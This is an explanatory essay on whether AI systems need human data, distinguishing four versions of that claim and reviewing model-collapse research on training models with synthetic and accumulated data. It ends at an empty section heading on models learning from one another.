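# Human Data and Independent Human Perspectives as a Source of Novelty for AI

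## What does it mean to say that AI needs human data?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. The models behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini acquired most of their abilities from things people had written, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Some researchers think AI will always need such material, or people who think independently of the machines. Others expect this need to fade as AI systems learn from simulations, experiments and their own practice.

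The dispute is about what people contribute to knowledge and invention, not how much they matter morally or who should govern. "AI needs human data" can mean several things, and writers often cite evidence for one meaning as if it supported another. Telling these meanings apart takes some knowledge of how developers build AI systems.

### How a language model learns

Developers begin by collecting a very large body of text and splitting it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Dolma, a collection that its makers published in full, holds three trillion tokens, about 85% of them from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's running snapshot of the public web. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model reads a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers outside computer science,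 gives the example of the words "The study found that", after which a model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men", and smaller shares on thousands of other tokens. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. After trillions of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of skill.

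A trained AI model has learned an approximation of a distribution, which is the range of things that can occur and how often each one does. In a distribution of medical cases, colds and back pain account for a large share, and any single rare disease accounts for almost none. The rare cases are the distribution's tails. Each is unlikely, but there are so many of them that a doctor who recognised only the common conditions would fail many patients.

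Models tend to be weak in the tails of their training distribution, partly because they have few examples there to learn from and partly because of how developers have them generate text. As Barolo explains, a model that samples purely at random picks odd tokens often enough to turn its text into nonsense. Most systems therefore shift probability toward the likelier tokens or cut off the least likely ones. This makes the output more typical than the writing the model learned from, so another model trained on that output would see fewer unusual examples.

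A freshly pretrained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training trains it to follow instructions, usually starting with demonstrations of good answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 13,000 demonstrations written by people. Later systems often use millions, from both people and other models. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

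The score can come from people or from a test. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes both methods with the same mathematics. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, training maximises the expected value of a reward *r(y, x)*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its prediction serves as *r*. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, *r* is 1 if the response matches a known correct answer and 0 if it does not. For code, *r* can instead depend on whether the response passes a suite of tests. More generally, a verifier is anything that separates good outputs from bad ones, such as a proof checker, a laboratory experiment or a human judge. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) notes that both methods still rely on human annotation, which makes them hard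 to scale up, even though verifiable rewards seem to avoid human judgement.

Synthetic data is training material that a model or program produced, and it now makes up a large part of what AI models train on. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, four of which trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. The builders wanted material that is scarce in human writing, above all step-by-step reasoning, so they had models from Alibaba and OpenAI write worked solutions to some 250 million mathematics problems. They also needed programming exercises. A model given the same request repeatedly tends to return similar exercises, so they included a programming concept and a snippet of real code in each request. This produced 259 million fairly distinct tasks, though 73% still ended by wishing the reader "Good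 luck!" The builders left most of this material unchecked because they reasoned that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound working.

Machines produced a little under half of such a corpus by token count, but nearly all of it derives from human work, because human writing trained the models that wrote the synthetic part and human code seeded the exercises. Both descriptions are accurate, so writers can choose whichever one suits their argument.

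### Four different claims

At least four claims travel under the same phrase:

- The archive claim: developers built AI from the archive, the fixed stock of human work recorded up to some date.
- The fresh-input claim: to go on learning, AI needs new writing, judgements, choices or ideas from living people.
- The independent-errors claim: people can correct AI because they go wrong in different places.
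- The standard claim: people supply the standard by which a discovery is worth making.

For language models, the archive claim is a matter of history that hardly anyone disputes, but it does not imply the fresh-input claim. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several European universities, shows how far a model can get with very little new human writing. The researchers took 58,698 Wikipedia articles, plus a few thousand pages of recipes and practical advice, and had models expand them into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. They then trained new models on nothing else. One with about 600 million parameters came within five points of a similar-sized model from Alibaba on multiple-choice tests, and within one point on open-ended questions, after training on a small fraction as much text. It fell well behind on tests that reward broad knowledge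 of the web, as one would expect from such a narrow set of sources. The experiment is not a clean test, because the models that did the expanding had themselves trained on far more human text, and because the researchers added 130 documents that covered recent events, among other things. Still, almost all the source material was old human work, which models then reworked.

An example from medicine shows how any one of the four could be true while the other three are false. Imagine four systems, the first three of which choose what to study by how much a result would improve their own predictions, regardless of what people want cured.

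The first system learned from every textbook, journal and patient record up to 2026. It now improves by running a robotic laboratory and analysing blood samples. Doctors learned from the same textbooks and miss the same diagnoses it does, so they cannot correct it. Only the archive claim is true here. The blood samples come from living people but contain nobody's judgement or ideas. If blood counted as fresh input, the fresh-input claim would be trivially true of medicine, because medicine is about bodies.

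A second hypothetical system learned physiology from simulations and sensors, without any medical texts, and a doctor's help would not improve its diagnoses. Yet it cannot learn whether a new drug makes people feel dizzy or numb until patients report it. The fresh-input claim is therefore true of this system, while the archive claim is false.

A program that reads scans could be trained entirely on simulated tumours and have nothing more to learn from people. A radiologist reading the same scans might still overlook different tumours, so the two together would catch more than either alone. The radiologist's reading is new human judgement, but it serves as a second opinion on the patient, and the program isn't trained on it. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found evidence of this kind of effect across more than 2,000 written case descriptions, where groups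 mixing physicians with language models beat lone physicians, lone models, and groups made up of only one or the other. That result supports the independent-errors claim for the models in the study, but it doesn't show whether the next model will need new text to train on.

The last system also learned without human writing, and no doctor can improve on its answers. But it follows a list of priorities that its designers gave it at the start. Chemistry can't settle whether a rare fatal disease should come before a common irritating one, or whether another month of life is worth constant nausea. Without the list, the system could still find molecules, but it would have no basis for ranking one that cures a disease above one that only changes the color of urine. Here the only true claim is that AI needs people to supply a standard, and they had to supply it just once.

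### How strong is the need?

"Need" is also ambiguous. It can mean that something is impossible without human input, that the result is worse without it, or that the input is worth its cost. Two essays from 2026 seem to contradict each other largely because they differ on which of these meanings applies.

Reed (2026) comes close to an impossibility claim in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He argues that AI systems confined to a data centre could not become broadly superintelligent, however well they did AI research, because the relevant data does not exist for most tasks. There is plenty of writing about how to negotiate or run a company, but there are very few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. He thinks some of the missing data could not exist yet even in principle, and so a better simulator could not supply it, because facts about what people want from a product come into being only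 when they choose.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defends the middle-strength version of the claim. It argues that companies now improve their data by drawing on human experts. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to imitate. Once AI surpasses the best humans, they can no longer supply better examples, so AI will have to produce its own, for instance by thinking about each one for much longer. The essay predicts that this will slow progress but not stop it, or even keep it from accelerating, because the handicap is about the same at every later step.

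Neither essay reports an experiment, and Forethought's figure of steps taking 50% longer is an illustration. Reed's argument looks strongest where success depends on what living people choose, and weaker where an instrument or a test can score the result, because an AI system could then practise without people.

Human input can improve a result without being worth its cost. Ten radiologists reading every scan would presumably find a few tumours that two would miss, but no hospital would pay for ten. A tiny contribution can still be worth having if it costs almost nothing, and an argument that people will stay useful to AI may depend only on contributions of this kind.

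### Today's systems and a superintelligence

Most of the evidence comes from current models, while many of the boldest claims concern superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Applying conclusions about one to the other is risky. Forethought points out that current models needed millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code that used the transformer (the design underlying most of them) in different settings to master the idea, because the paper that introduced it was not enough. A human student needs far less. The need for so much human text may therefore be a flaw in current methods that a better learning algorithm would remove.

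Some well-known researchers are betting on that. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, now runs a start-up that aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing AI. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it is valued at $5 billion. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", so they also reject the main substitute for the human archive. These researchers can cite AlphaZero as a precedent. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* recounts that it mastered chess in four hours of training. AlphaZero improved by playing against copies of itself,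 but chess has exact rules and an indisputable result, which most of medicine lacks.

A better learner would affect the four claims differently. The archive claim would stay true of any superintelligence descended from today's models, just as a professor will always have learned to read from a parent. The fresh-input claim would weaken. The independent-errors claim would depend on whether the superintelligence still made mistakes that people could catch. The standard claim depends least on ability, because skill at finding things does not by itself determine which things are worth finding.

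### New to whom, and good for what?

Whether something is new depends on who encounters it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical machine that keeps designing aircraft. A mouse finds every design new but understands none of them. An engineering student finds them new and can learn from them. An alien with vast knowledge of flight understands the designs but is not surprised by them. So a claim that AI has produced something new is incomplete unless it specifies whether the thing is new to the model, its user, or everyone so far.

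Value is different from novelty. A television that keeps jumping to random channels, another of their examples, supplies plenty of novelty but nothing worth remembering. Similarly, a medical model could list a million molecules that no chemist has ever made, nearly all of them useless. An old drug that turns out to prevent strokes would be very valuable even though its molecule isn't new. An experiment showing that models lose variety is evidence about novelty, but it is evidence about value only when combined with an argument that some of the lost variety was worth having.

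The people who make these claims work in four fields and do not always read one another's work. Some writers on the long-term future argue that a superintelligence would keep people around to learn from them. Theorists of cultural evolution, who study how skills and ideas build up over generations, credit invention more to large, varied and well-connected populations than to lone geniuses, which lends some support to both the fresh-input and the independent-errors claims. Researchers who study open-ended systems, such as Hughes and colleagues, want machines that keep making discoveries indefinitely, and they encounter the standard claim when they ask who must find those discoveries interesting. The fresh-input claim is publicly prominent mainly because of a fourth group, the researchers who study model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) reported this deterioration in *AI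 models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, where it affected models that learn from the output of earlier ones.

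## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models?

When a model trains on another model's output, it picks up that model's errors and adds some of its own. Over several generations these errors build up into model collapse. The founding result on the subject is a July 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues, who worried mainly about the web. As model-written pages accumulate there, developers who collect web text will train new models partly on the output of old ones, even unintentionally. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers need lasting access to human data, and that anyone who had copied the web before chatbots became popular would have an advantage.

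They describe an early and a late stage. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original data, though its typical output may still look fine. In late collapse, the output has little in common with the original data and usually varies much less. Other researchers use "collapse" for other kinds of deterioration, as *Context Collapse* (2026) notes, so two papers that disagree about collapse may be measuring different things.

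### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three errors that compound from one generation to the next. The first, which they consider the most important, comes from finite samples. A model generates a limited amount of text, so some rare things will be missing from it by chance. With an infinite sample, this error would disappear.

Limited expressiveness is a different problem because more data does not fix it. Suppose the data form two separate clusters and the model can fit only a single bell curve. The curve will peak somewhere between the clusters, where there may be hardly any data. On its own, this error is introduced only in the first generation, since the next model can reproduce a single bell curve.

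The last error comes from the training procedure, which may favour some solutions over better ones even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The errors also interact. A more flexible model can fit the true pattern more closely, but it can just as easily fit the chance features of one sample and pass them on to the next model.

### How a rare item disappears

Finite sampling alone is enough to cause collapse, even in a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly and so has neither of the other two errors. If an item has probability *q*, the probability that *M* independent draws all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*M*. For a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, the chance that a sample of 1,000 patient records contains no cases is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, even though the expected number of cases is one.

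If the disease is absent, the model gives it a probability of zero, so none of the records it generates will mention the disease, and every later model will train on records without it. If the disease is present, it has a similar chance of being missing from the next sample. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, derive a formula for this kind of repeated sampling. By that formula, the chance that the disease has disappeared is about 53% after two samples and 84% after ten.

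Common items are much safer. By the same formula, one that occurs 100 times in the original data has less than one chance in ten million of disappearing within ten generations, and about one in seven within a hundred. The time it takes to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word first occurred, so the tails disappear first. With language, a bigger sample helps only up to a point, because any collection, however large, has some words and phrases that occur just once, and each of those has a 37% chance of being absent from the next sample.

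If the process runs long enough, only one item remains. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so in one case out of 1,000 the model would end up generating only patients with the rare disease.

The loss is irreversible as long as each model is trained only on a sample of the previous model's output, because nothing in that sample indicates what earlier samples contained. Having no cases of the disease is then an absorbing state, meaning one that a process can enter but not leave. Real language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, so a lost phrase could reappear by chance, but nothing in the training data would make it more likely than countless phrases that nobody ever wrote. Anyone who kept the original records can reverse the loss by adding the missing cases back to the training data.

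### Why the spread shrinks

The second worked example concerns quantities that vary continuously, such as height. Suppose researchers measure 101 people and fit a bell curve, also called a Gaussian, which has a mean and a variance (a measure of how widely the values spread). They then draw 101 imaginary heights from the curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat. Suresh and colleagues show that each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor:

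new variance = old variance × (χ²₁₀₀ / 100)

Here χ²₁₀₀ is a random number from the chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of samples. The factor averages exactly 1 and is typically about 14% above or below it. A rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves 1.14 × 0.86, or about 0.98, of the variance, so the variance tends to shrink over time. The logarithm of the factor averages about −1/100, so the typical variance is multiplied by roughly exp(−1/100) each generation and falls to about 0.37 of its original value after 100 generations.

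The average variance over many runs nevertheless stays where it started. If the variance is equally likely to rise or fall by 14% in each generation, the four equally likely outcomes after two generations are 1.30, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.74 times the original. They average 1, although three of the four are below it. Over hundreds of generations, very large increases in a few runs keep the average steady while the variance shrinks in nearly all the rest. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated 10,000 runs with 100 samples and a known mean, where the same arithmetic applies. After 100 generations, about 10% of the runs had less than a twentieth of their original variance, and after 500 generations, over 70% did. In at least one run, the variance had grown more than 10,000-fold. They argue that the typical run is the one to worry about because a developer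 trains only one line of models.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that, in general, if the sample size stays fixed, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. Meanwhile the mean wanders at random, so the final curve is too narrow and in the wrong place.

This loss of variety can be slow. With a million samples per generation, the typical variance would take about a million generations to fall to 0.37 of the original, and Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse could be very slow for models that fit their data nearly optimally. In simple cases, increasing the sample size each generation can stop the drift altogether. Xu and colleagues calculate that, when the task is to estimate a mean, doubling the sample every generation keeps the expected squared error below twice that of the first model, however many generations follow. The mathematics therefore establishes that a closed loop with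 a fixed sample size loses variety, but experiments are needed to measure how fast this happens in a real neural network with all three errors at work.

### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 34 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m's perplexity on wikitext2 fell from 115 to 34 after further training on the real articles.

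They then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next model. They repeated this process up to a ninth generation. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity on real Wikipedia articles worsened by 20 to 28 points, to roughly 54 to 62. That is a serious loss, but still far better than 115, so the later models had learned a good deal about Wikipedia from model-written text. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation, performance degraded only slightly. These models also made ten passes through their training data instead of five, so the difference may not come entirely from the original data.

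With each generation, more of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, as the theory predicts. But a small and growing share consisted of sequences that the first model would hardly ever have produced, because errors had built up over the generations. One prompt concerned the builders of medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a muddled passage on Revival architecture. By the fifth generation the continuation was a list of languages, and by the ninth it was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The researchers suspected that repetition might be causing the collapse, but when they penalised it, perplexity doubled compared with the original runs.

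The experiment used a tiny model that was not very good to begin with, which limits what we can conclude from it. In the church passage, for example, the first model dated one building to both the 18th century and the late 19th. A stronger model would make fewer errors to pass on, although it might also copy the errors in its data more faithfully.

The researchers also used fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. OPT-125m had already learned English from a large body of human text before the experiment began. The results therefore can't show what would happen to a model trained only on synthetic text, though one would expect it to do worse. The researchers claim that the effect would be easy to reproduce in larger models without fine-tuning, but they decided not to try because of the energy it would take.

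The experiment's most serious limitation is its use of beam search. To write each continuation, the program tracked the five most likely partial texts at every step and returned the most likely one at the end. This discards by design unusual wording that random sampling might have kept. Both worked examples assume fair random draws, which beam search does not make. The experiment therefore cannot separate the harm of training on a model's output from the harm of training on its most predictable output.

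### Images of faces and digits

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) separates those two effects in image models. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder. The researchers trained every generation from scratch and varied how strongly the sampling favoured typical images. They trained one kind of model on 70,000 photographs of faces, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, and another on 60,000 handwritten digits. They scored the results for quality (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) and for variety (the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones).

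In the simplest setup, each new model trained only on images from its predecessor, 70,000 faces or 60,000 digits at a time. With fair sampling, both quality and variety fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the first faces grew stronger with every generation and was obvious by the fifth. By the tenth, the digits were illegible. When sampling favoured typical images, the digits stayed readable but came to look like copies of a single set of ten, and the score for variety dropped to zero. Favouring typical output therefore speeds up the loss of variety, as one would suspect of beam search, but the fair samples deteriorated too.

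In another version of the experiment, the training set contained all 70,000 real faces plus the synthetic faces from every earlier generation. The models still got worse, but more slowly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion about accumulating data this way.

The deterioration stopped when each generation also trained on new real images. When a digit model trained on 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 synthetic ones per generation, its quality settled at the same level whether the first model had trained on 2,000 digits or 3,000. In simulations with bell curves, a moderate amount of synthetic data improved the result, because it carried over information from the real samples used to train earlier models. Too much synthetic data made the result worse, and the safe amount was smaller when the sampling favoured typical values.

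In this experiment, "fresh real data" meant only more digits from the same source as the old ones, with no new ideas in them. The models needed a continuing supply of real samples of what they were modelling. For faces, a camera can provide those samples. The result supports the fresh-input claim most directly when the thing being modelled is what people write, choose or think.

### What later work confirmed

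Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, find the same pattern in language models and several families of image model. Rare cases appear less often, variety falls, and performance on unusual material suffers early. The pattern also occurs in systems that combine text and images. When a program that writes captions and a program that draws pictures learn from each other, a bias in either spreads to both, and rare objects and attributes vanish first. *SynthSentry* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that write computer code. Xie and Hu know of no systematic study of speech.

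The review is good evidence that the effect is general, but weaker evidence of how dangerous it is in practice. It reports no new experiments, and many of the studies it covers used closed loops, which few developers would choose. Its claim that recovery is "nearly impossible" is based on earlier work on such loops and does not apply to a developer who still has the original data.

Separate studies have addressed the weaknesses of the OPT-125m experiment. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) trained models from scratch, and the models' output shrank to a handful of distinct strings. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, used two models with about 7 billion parameters, more than 50 times the size of OPT-125m, and random sampling instead of beam search. Over ten generations of 50,000 passages each, rare forms disappeared before common ones,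 much as irregular forms do when people pass a language on.

They also found that collapse can look like progress at first. One measure, of how consistently sentences with similar meanings share a similar structure, rose for three generations to 0.47, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It also rose when they started from artificial text that was already perfectly regular, so the rise was not just the result of cleaning up messy data. A developer who stopped checking after two or three generations might have concluded that the models were improving. However, these were still fine-tuning experiments, with sampling settings that somewhat favored likely tokens.

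The speed of collapse is less certain than its direction. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that a software setting can cause very rapid collapse. Programs that generate text use random numbers to help choose each word, and a starting number, called the seed, determines the sequence of those numbers. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, setting one seed for a whole batch gives every text in it the same random numbers. If the researcher reuses the seed in the next generation, the same numbers favour the same words again, after training has already made those words more likely.

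Liu and Han trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 2,100 of its own texts per generation. With the same seed each time, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. When they changed the seed between generations, the share ended at about 0.95, and when every text had its own seed, it barely changed. Without the repeated draws, five of their eight models drifted slowly, which fits the theory of gradually accumulating errors. The other three became incoherent within three generations, even though their vocabulary remained varied. Liu and Han also found signs of the shared-seed problem in the released data of one peer-reviewed study of collapse in a 27-billion-parameter model. The problem cannot explain the *Nature* result, because that study used beam search, which makes no random draws, but it may explain some of the other very fast collapses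 researchers have reported.

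## Does keeping the original human data prevent collapse?

Developers seldom delete their old data when they train a new model, but the worst collapse occurs in closed loops where each generation's output replaces all the earlier data, a setup called replacement. Under accumulation, each generation's output is added to the earlier data, so the original text stays in the training set through every generation.

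*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* compares the two regimes in small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters. The researchers pretrained each model from scratch, starting with TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of very simple children's stories. Each model then generated a dataset of the same size, which either replaced the old data or was added to it, and the next model trained on the result. The researchers measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better. Under replacement, loss rose over the generations for every model size, and by the eighth generation the largest model was producing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Under accumulation, loss stayed level or fell.

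Accumulation also gives later models more data to train on, which might have explained the difference. So the researchers also tested replacing the data with synthetic sets that grew as fast as the accumulated ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

Accumulation worked less well for some kinds of data. It kept loss roughly constant for eight generations in a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. But in variational autoencoders, an older kind of image generator, loss on photographs of faces kept rising, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories.

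These experiments do not show that the retained data has to be human. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the stories were "real" only because the researchers tested every model against them. The language experiment shows that models stay accurate on a target when a sample of that target remains in the training data, whether people or models produced it.

### Why the error stops growing

The same paper explains the result with linear regression, which estimates how inputs such as age and weight combine to predict an outcome such as blood pressure. The first model fits real measurements from *T* patients. It then predicts the patients' blood pressure, adds random noise like that in the original measurements, and passes these invented outcomes to the next model.

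Under replacement, each model keeps its predecessor's error and adds an independent one of the same average size. If the first model's expected squared error is E₁, the *n*th model's is *n* × E₁.

Under accumulation, the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the training data. The invented outcomes are centred on the current model's predictions, so only their random noise can move the next model, and it moves it only 1/*i* as far. Squaring this gives an added error of 1/*i*²:

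error after *n* generations = E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

After ten generations, the error is 10 times E₁ under replacement and 1.55 times E₁ under accumulation. Under accumulation, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times E₁, no matter how many generations follow.

In an intermediate regime, the developer discards the old data but makes each new synthetic set larger, so that the *i*th is *i* times the size of the first. The error then grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which is roughly the logarithm of *n*. It reaches 2.9 times E₁ after ten generations and 5.2 times after a hundred, and it keeps growing without limit. The developer could make the sets grow faster, but this soon becomes expensive. Xu and colleagues show that if each generation's estimate is also slightly biased in the same direction, the sets must grow faster than the square of the generation number, which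 means over 10,000 times the original amount of data by the hundredth generation.

Accumulating data also requires more computing, since the tenth model must process ten times as much data as the first. A developer with fixed computing power could instead train each model on a random sample from the growing pool, no larger than the original dataset. When the task is estimating a mean, sampling raises the upper limit on the error from 1.64 to about 2.9 times the first model's error, because each sample adds its own error and later batches inherit part of it. The error remains bounded, but by the tenth generation each original record has only a one in ten chance of being in the sample.

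### When more data stops helping

Limiting the error is a weaker result than reducing it. Ten batches of real measurements would have cut the error to about a tenth of E₁, whereas one real batch and nine synthetic ones leave it at 1.55 times E₁. The synthetic batches did the model little harm but gave it no new information.

Whether extra data keeps improving a model is the question that Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, ask. They analyse a single round of training in which a share *p* of the data is synthetic, with outcomes that follow a slightly wrong rule. The number *c*² measures how wrong it is. With plenty of data, the error is approximately

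σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

where *n* is the number of examples, *d* the number of inputs and σ² the amount of noise. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second does not, so improvement eventually stalls unless the synthetic share falls toward zero.

The researchers stress that even a 1% synthetic share can cause this. But *p* is squared, so a 1% share leaves a floor of only *c*²/10,000. If *c*² and σ² both equal 1, the floor matches the ordinary sampling error only when there are 10,000 examples per input. With half the data synthetic, the floor is *c*²/4, which is 2,500 times as high.

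This theorem is compatible with the accumulation theorem. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the synthetic data stays equally wrong however large the dataset becomes. In the accumulation theorem, the synthetic outcomes come from models fitted to the real batch, so a larger real batch would make those outcomes more accurate.

For their language experiment, Dohmatob and colleagues used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and BabiStories, a collection of children's stories written by a language model. Moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed the gains from additional data. They expected the gains to stop eventually, but the experiment did not reach that point. The gains did level off in small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits.

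Developers could try to prevent collapse by giving synthetic examples less weight. In one analysis, when real data is plentiful, the best weight for flawed synthetic data is close to zero. This is nearly the same as discarding the synthetic data, and developers have to know which examples are synthetic to do it.

### How accumulation can fail

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) extend the positive results on accumulating data to a broad class of models trained by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. They prove that the final model can stay close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. Each generation needs enough samples, but the number required grows very slowly with the number of generations. The most important condition is smoothness, which means that a small change in a model's parameters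 makes only a small change in what it generates.

They also construct a case where accumulation fails almost at once. The true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the model can also assign some probability to values between 2 and 3. The more probability it assigns there, the more sharply it can concentrate part of that probability on a single point. The nearly perfect first model leaves only a tiny probability in the wrong region, but however large the sample, there is a fixed chance that at least one synthetic value will land there. If one does, the second model can make the data most probable by putting an extremely narrow spike on that value, so it ends up far from the truth even though every original data point is still in the training set.

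Barzilai and Shamir acknowledge that this construction is artificial and think neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. Still, the example proves that keeping the original data does not by itself guarantee that a model avoids collapse.

A more practical failure can happen before training starts, when analysts narrow thousands of possible inputs to those that seem most closely related to the outcome. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, show that model-made outcomes can distort this choice. They took a dataset with 71 observations of 4,088 genes and replaced the real outcomes with those from successive models. The selected genes drifted away from those that would have been selected using the real outcomes, and a final model that used the drifted selection did worse even when it was trained on real outcomes. Accumulation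 can prevent this if the relevant genes still rank above the irrelevant ones in the pooled data, but if the ranking has already reversed, more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong ranking.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern error on real data: any increase, a catastrophic increase, or an increase without limit. Another is a change in how much a model gains from additional data. In the other four, the output's variance shrinks toward zero, distinct groups vanish or merge, the tails disappear, or the model generates things that the real data would never contain.

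Two teams have disagreed about the same graph. When Alemohammad and colleagues accumulated synthetic faces alongside the real ones, a measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the error had risen, while *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counts it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error stopped rising. Both teams accept the same numbers and disagree only about what counts as collapse, so no further experiment could settle this.

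Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic scenarios are easy to avoid, largely because those scenarios depend on developers deleting their data after every generation. But they consider the loss of tails a real threat, and the disagreement about it is substantive. A model's average loss barely reflects its performance on rare cases. Suppose a disease accounts for one in 1,000 records and the model predicts those records about as well as any others. If its loss on them then doubled, its average loss would rise by only 0.1%. So although the average loss stayed level in the TinyStories experiment, the tails could still have been seriously damaged, and the missing glasses suggest that such damage occurs.

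Keeping the original data partly protects the tails. A disease that appears in one of 1,000 records can vanish permanently if synthetic data replaces the originals, but accumulation prevents this because the original record remains. However, if the first synthetic batch contains no cases, the disease's share of the data halves, and the next model will generate it half as often. Accumulation also can't restore a disease that the original records missed.

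### Is one real data point enough?

In May 2026, a King's College London press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), announced that a single data point from the outside world could prevent collapse. The underlying paper, *Lost in Retraining* by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026, studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events. In the cases they study, a closed loop that uses maximum likelihood always collapses. Adding one outside data point can prevent this, even if the number of synthetic points grows without limit.

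The theorem requires an outside point in every round of training, which is easy to miss in the phrase "a single data point". Synthetic data is centred on the current model, so it moves the next model in a random direction. The outside point moves it only slightly, but always toward the same place. Adding more synthetic data weakens both effects, so the balance between them stays the same.

Avoiding collapse this way doesn't make the model accurate. For example, a Poisson model might estimate a hospital's emergency admissions, which average 10 patients an hour, from data that includes one real hour per round. By Jangjoo and colleagues' formula, its estimate would vary around 10 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, whether each round contains a thousand synthetic hours or a billion. A single estimate from 1,000 real hours would typically be off by 0.1. The loop would need about 500 real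 hours in every round to match that.

It also matters whether the real data is new. If the hospital reuses the same hour in every round, and 14 patients happened to arrive in that hour, the estimate will fluctuate around 14 instead of the true average. Reusing one record can prevent collapse but leave the model biased toward that record. A large archive causes much less bias, because its average is close to the true average.

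In some of these models, a rule that penalises extreme parameter values can prevent collapse without any outside data. The model then settles on values the rule favours, which may not be the true ones. Marsili tells Foffano in *Lost in Retraining*, an article from the physics institute ICTP, that many realistic systems use such methods. Large neural networks also have far more parameters than this theory assumes. According to King's College London, the team found similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, but has yet to test larger networks.

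For a developer, the share of fresh data is more informative than the minimum. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies the type of model behind most image generators. If a share α of each round's data is fresh, about (1 − α)^(2*m*) of an error remains after *m* generations. With 10% fresh data, about 12% remains after ten generations, and with 50%, about a millionth remains. But each generation also makes new errors, and if these don't become smaller over time, the model never fully matches the real data.

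### Models that learn from one another

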